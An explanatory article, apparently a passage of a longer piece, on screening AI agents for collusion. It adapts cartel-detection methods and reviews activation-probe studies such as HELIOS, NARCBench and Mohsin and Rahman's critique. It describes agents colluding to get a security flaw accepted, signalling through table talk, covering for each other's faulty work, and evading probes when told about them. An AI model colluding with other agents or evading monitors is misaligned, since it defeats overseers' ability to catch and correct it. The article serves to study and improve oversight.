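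Authorities have become more interested in screens partly because fewer cartel members are confessing. Applications for leniency fell by 64 percent worldwide between 2015 and 2020. Brazil's competition authority opened its first investigation based on its screening tool, Cérebro, in 2018. The tool compares the prices and wording of rival bids, as well as the hidden data in the files. South Korea's tool once gave high scores to so many contracts that officials struggled to choose which to investigate. Screens seldom prove a violation, so authorities mostly use them to decide what to investigate.

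They also need data on losing bids. An analyst who saw only the winning bid of 118 could not calculate the spread. *Rigged bids, real costs* (CMA, 2026) describes the UK competition authority's trials of a screening tool with three government departments. The trials have produced some leads, but public bodies don't routinely collect losing bids in a usable form.

### Screens for AI agents

Idowu and colleagues adapt these methods to AI agents. The operator would log the agents' messages, their actions, and whatever they read from or write to shared memory. A separate monitoring system with no stake in the task would look for suspicious patterns, such as prices that stay oddly stable. A strong enough pattern would trigger an audit, and the operator would also audit some cases at random so that agents couldn't predict when they would be checked. Auditors could replay an episode with the agents'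 communication cut off and see whether they still coordinated.

AI agents are in some ways easier to screen for collusion than builders, because an operator can record everything they do and run them again. But screening requires comparing what the agents did with what independent agents would have done, which the overseer may not know.

Suppose two models review 1,000 designs, and each approves 90 percent of them. If their verdicts were independent, they would be expected to agree on 82 percent of the designs, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Suppose they agree on 89 percent instead. That is almost six standard deviations above the expected figure, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But two honest models whose verdicts had a correlation of 0.4 would also agree on about 89 percent, and correlated errors of roughly that size are common among models that aren't colluding.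 Whether the agreement is evidence of coordination therefore depends on how correlated the verdicts of honest models would be.

The overseer could try to measure the models' baseline rate of agreement by having them review designs in isolation. If they agree much more often when they can talk, their communication is affecting their reviews. But this doesn't prove collusion, because honest reviewers also change their minds when a colleague points out a fault. The same rate of agreement in both conditions doesn't rule out collusion either, since copies that predict each other's answers can collude without talking.

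Competition authorities can learn from past cases, including tenders where they later proved a cartel. The OECD says the kind of machine learning best suited to screening needs such examples, correctly labelled. An operator putting AI agents to a new use may have none. If the agents were already colluding when the operator began recording them, a screen based on those records would treat collusion as normal.

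### Measuring a model's internal state

The internal state that an activation probe reads consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which a language model computes while it produces a word. To build a probe, researchers record activations from examples of two kinds, say colluding and honest agents, and find the weighted sum of the numbers that best separates them. The sum for a new agent is its score,

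s = z · d,

where z is the list of activations, put on a common scale, and d is the list of weights.

Rose and colleagues built a framework called HELIOS that applies a probe to every agent in a group and combines the scores. They also built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test it. In its core scenarios, four agents discuss a choice between two options and vote. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. In the collusive version, two of the agents have secret instructions to favour the patient whom a major donor prefers, and a private channel in which to plan. Rose and colleagues trained their probes on these committees and then tested them, without retraining, on two other kinds of task:

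- six types of joint work, including code reviews in which a programmer and a reviewer conspire to get a security flaw accepted
- blackjack games in which one agent keeps track of the cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more

### Combining the scores when the colluders are unknown

The overseer doesn't know which agents to compare, but it can turn their scores into a verdict on the group in several ways. One is to take the highest score, which Rose and colleagues call Peak Suspicion. Another, Deception Split, is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest, on the assumption that two of the four agents are colluding. The invented scores below show how these methods differ.

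| Situation | Scores of the four agents | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents collude | 2.1, 1.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| One honest agent has an unusual score | 2.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| An unfamiliar task raises every score | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| All four agents collude | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Peak Suspicion can't distinguish any of these situations. Deception Split avoids a false alarm when the whole group's scores rise for an innocent reason, which also means it misses collusion by the whole group. This is a serious weakness if the agents are near-copies that tend to act alike.

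A third method, Activation Alignment, measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores. Agents encoding or decoding a signal may process a conversation differently from those that are only chatting. The remaining two methods each train another classifier, one on the pattern of scores and the other on all the agents' activations, sorted by score.

If the number of colluders is unknown, the overseer only needs to test one group of each size, because the most suspicious group of a given size is made up of the agents with the highest scores. With ten agents, the overseer compares the top scorer with the rest, then the top two, and so on up to the top nine, correcting for the size of each group.

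### How well the probes work

Rose and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best of the five methods for each model and task.

| Model | Committees | Other joint work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
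| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

These results overstate how well a real overseer would do, because the best method was chosen afterwards and an overseer would have to choose one beforehand. On GPT-OSS-20B's blackjack games, Activation Alignment scored 0.99, but Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

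The blackjack results are still impressive compared with those of AI judges that read the table talk. Qwen3-32B flagged only 1 of 20 collusive games. Claude Sonnet 5, told only to watch for anything suspicious, flagged every game, honest or not. When it saw examples of collusion from the committees, as the probes had, it caught 11 of the 20 with no false alarms. It got every game right only after seeing examples of card-counting signals, which an overseer is unlikely to have in advance.

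A method can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that an overseer needs. On the six types of joint work, the best method for Llama caught only 38 percent of collusive runs when Rose and colleagues set the threshold to allow 1 percent false alarms. This figure is rough because there were only 36 honest runs. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight agents instead of four, no method had an AUROC above 0.74 on the joint work, although collusion in blackjack remained easy to detect.

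### Collusion that nobody instructed

The colluders in NARCBench had been told to collude, but an overseer is more worried about models that collude on their own. Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on a task in which two agents had to accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A software fault prevented the agents from sending each other enough text for a proper check, and they often accepted the work anyway. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something Rose and colleagues counted as collusion, but according to an AI judge, the agents stated a collusive reason in only two rounds.

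The probes transferred poorly. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. The probes may not have missed collusion, though, because Rose and colleagues can't say whether the agents were deliberately colluding or just showing poor judgment.

They also tried to recreate the July incident on a small scale by giving agents a shared board where one of them could ask for help. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution. The methods' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four examples are too few to support any conclusion.

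### Detecting the instruction instead of the choice

The training data may explain the poor transfer. In NARCBench's training data, every colluder has a secret instruction to collude and no honest agent does, so a probe could separate the two groups by recognising the instruction, whatever the agents decided to do. Rose and colleagues checked whether a probe could separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it couldn't. But neither half had the instruction, so this check could not have shown whether a probe was recognising it.

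Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested the explanation in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same collusive instruction but refused it. Their benchmark has 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. A probe trained as Rose and colleagues describe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, no better than guessing. Another published type of detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal, flagged 88 percent of the colluders and 85 percent of the refusers.

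Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined, which the probe could have used. When they removed the instructions and the private messages and measured the activations again, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe had never seen inputs like these in training, which may explain part of the fall. However, it also flagged 59 percent of the runs in which agents kept the instruction but never acted on it, compared with 90 percent of the runs in which they acted on it.

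They identify two other ways in which studies can make a detector look better than it is:

- A study may score the agents after the vote. In the committee task, a rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option scored 0.990. Before the vote, the same rule caught nothing.
- A study may compare a probe with monitors that read only the public discussion. In 57 percent of the attempts, no colluder argued for the group's option in public before the vote, so there was little for a reader to find. Mohsin and Rahman built the best reader of public positions they could, and it caught 5 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

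To test whether activations contain the choice itself, the researchers gave every agent the same invitation to collude and let it decide. A probe trained to separate those who joined from those who refused can't rely on the instruction, since both groups received it. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 when the researchers removed the instruction from the original colluders and refusers, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. But the best version of the probe caught only 45 percent of collusion attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and more training examples didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly in private.

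In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned collusion. The probe trained on instructed colluders separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. This is encouraging for detecting a hidden goal, although the probe might have been responding to some other trace of the training text. The alarm threshold did not carry over. It was meant to give 1 percent false alarms, but while the probe flagged every collusive run, it also flagged 21 to 28 percent of the honest ones.

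These tests used three open models of moderate size, and one person wrote all the scenarios. A probe that detects secret instructions would still help an overseer find agents that an outsider has hijacked, since the overseer wouldn't have seen those instructions. But Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing on published examples of collusion that had arisen without instructions. A simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89 on those examples because the agents discussed their collusion openly.

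### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is collusive, and a detector catches 95 percent of collusive cases and flags 1 percent of honest ones. Among a million cases, 100 are collusive, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest cases. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, about 1 percent, are correct.

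The table gives the share of correct alarms for other false-alarm rates and levels of collusion. The detector catches 95 percent of collusion throughout.

| Cases that are collusive | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

When collusion is this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate matters far more than catching the last few colluders. A low rate is also hard to verify, because a tester would need about 30,000 honest cases without a single false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.01 percent. Mohsin and Rahman's largest set had 3,894. When they moved a probe between committees and code reviews without adjusting the threshold, its false-alarm rate rose from 1 percent to 2.5 percent in one direction and 4 percent in the other.

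A detector whose alarms are 99 percent false can still be useful. It reduces a million cases to about 10,000, and an investigator who checks them all will find one case of collusion for every 106 alarms, compared with one for every 10,000 cases chosen at random. Competition authorities use screens this way. The approach works only if someone has the resources to investigate the alarms and can then tell collusion from innocence.

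A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Applying such a test, of the same quality, to the flagged cases would raise the share of correct alarms from 1 percent to 47 percent. But two tests that both respond to a secret instruction would both wrongly flag every agent that refused it. If attackers sent malicious instructions to 1,000 agents and 100 obeyed, a detector that flags 88 percent of those that obey and 85 percent of those that refuse would flag 853 agents, only about one in ten of which had obeyed.

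Rose and colleagues also describe a way to accumulate evidence over many rounds of a conversation while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit. They have not yet tested it at scale, and the limit holds only if the overseer correctly models how honest agents score.

### Which methods depend on the capability gap

An overseer can count how often two models agree, however capable the models are. The capability gap matters when the overseer has to work out why they agree. A cartel investigator can find out whether a steel shortage explains a set of matching bids. But if ten models say their matching verdicts follow from an obscure fact about corrosion, an overseer who can't assess that fact can't tell whether it explains the agreement.

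More capable colluders will also be better at avoiding known patterns, just as builders who have heard of the spread test can vary their losing bids. The OECD survey points out that a cartel could hide completely only by not raising its prices, so a screen can limit a cartel's gains without ever catching it. This is less reassuring for the chemical plant, where the colluders may need only one false approval, which would leave no pattern to detect.

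The capability gap between overseer and agents most directly affects an AI judge that reads transcripts, because the judge has to understand what the agents are doing. A probe doesn't have to follow their reasoning. Across the four models in NARCBench, detection with probes improved roughly with model size, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and nobody has shown that the improvement continues for models much more capable than their overseer.

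Agents might also learn to keep their activations from revealing collusion. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, the probe caught 55 percent of collusion attempts, down from 87 percent. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss. But these agents had no practice at evading the probe, and a model rewarded during training for escaping detection could be much better at it.

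The gap also affects how researchers obtain examples for training a probe. When they instruct agents to collude, they know which agents are the colluders. To collect examples of uninstructed collusion, someone has to decide whether two agents that approved bad work were covering for each other or had missed the fault. Rose and colleagues could not settle this even for short tasks that people can understand.

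Probes also require access to a model's activations. The University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* explains that developers have this access to their own models, as does anyone who runs a model whose weights are public. An overseer who uses a closed model over the internet has to rely on its developer to run the probe and report the results.
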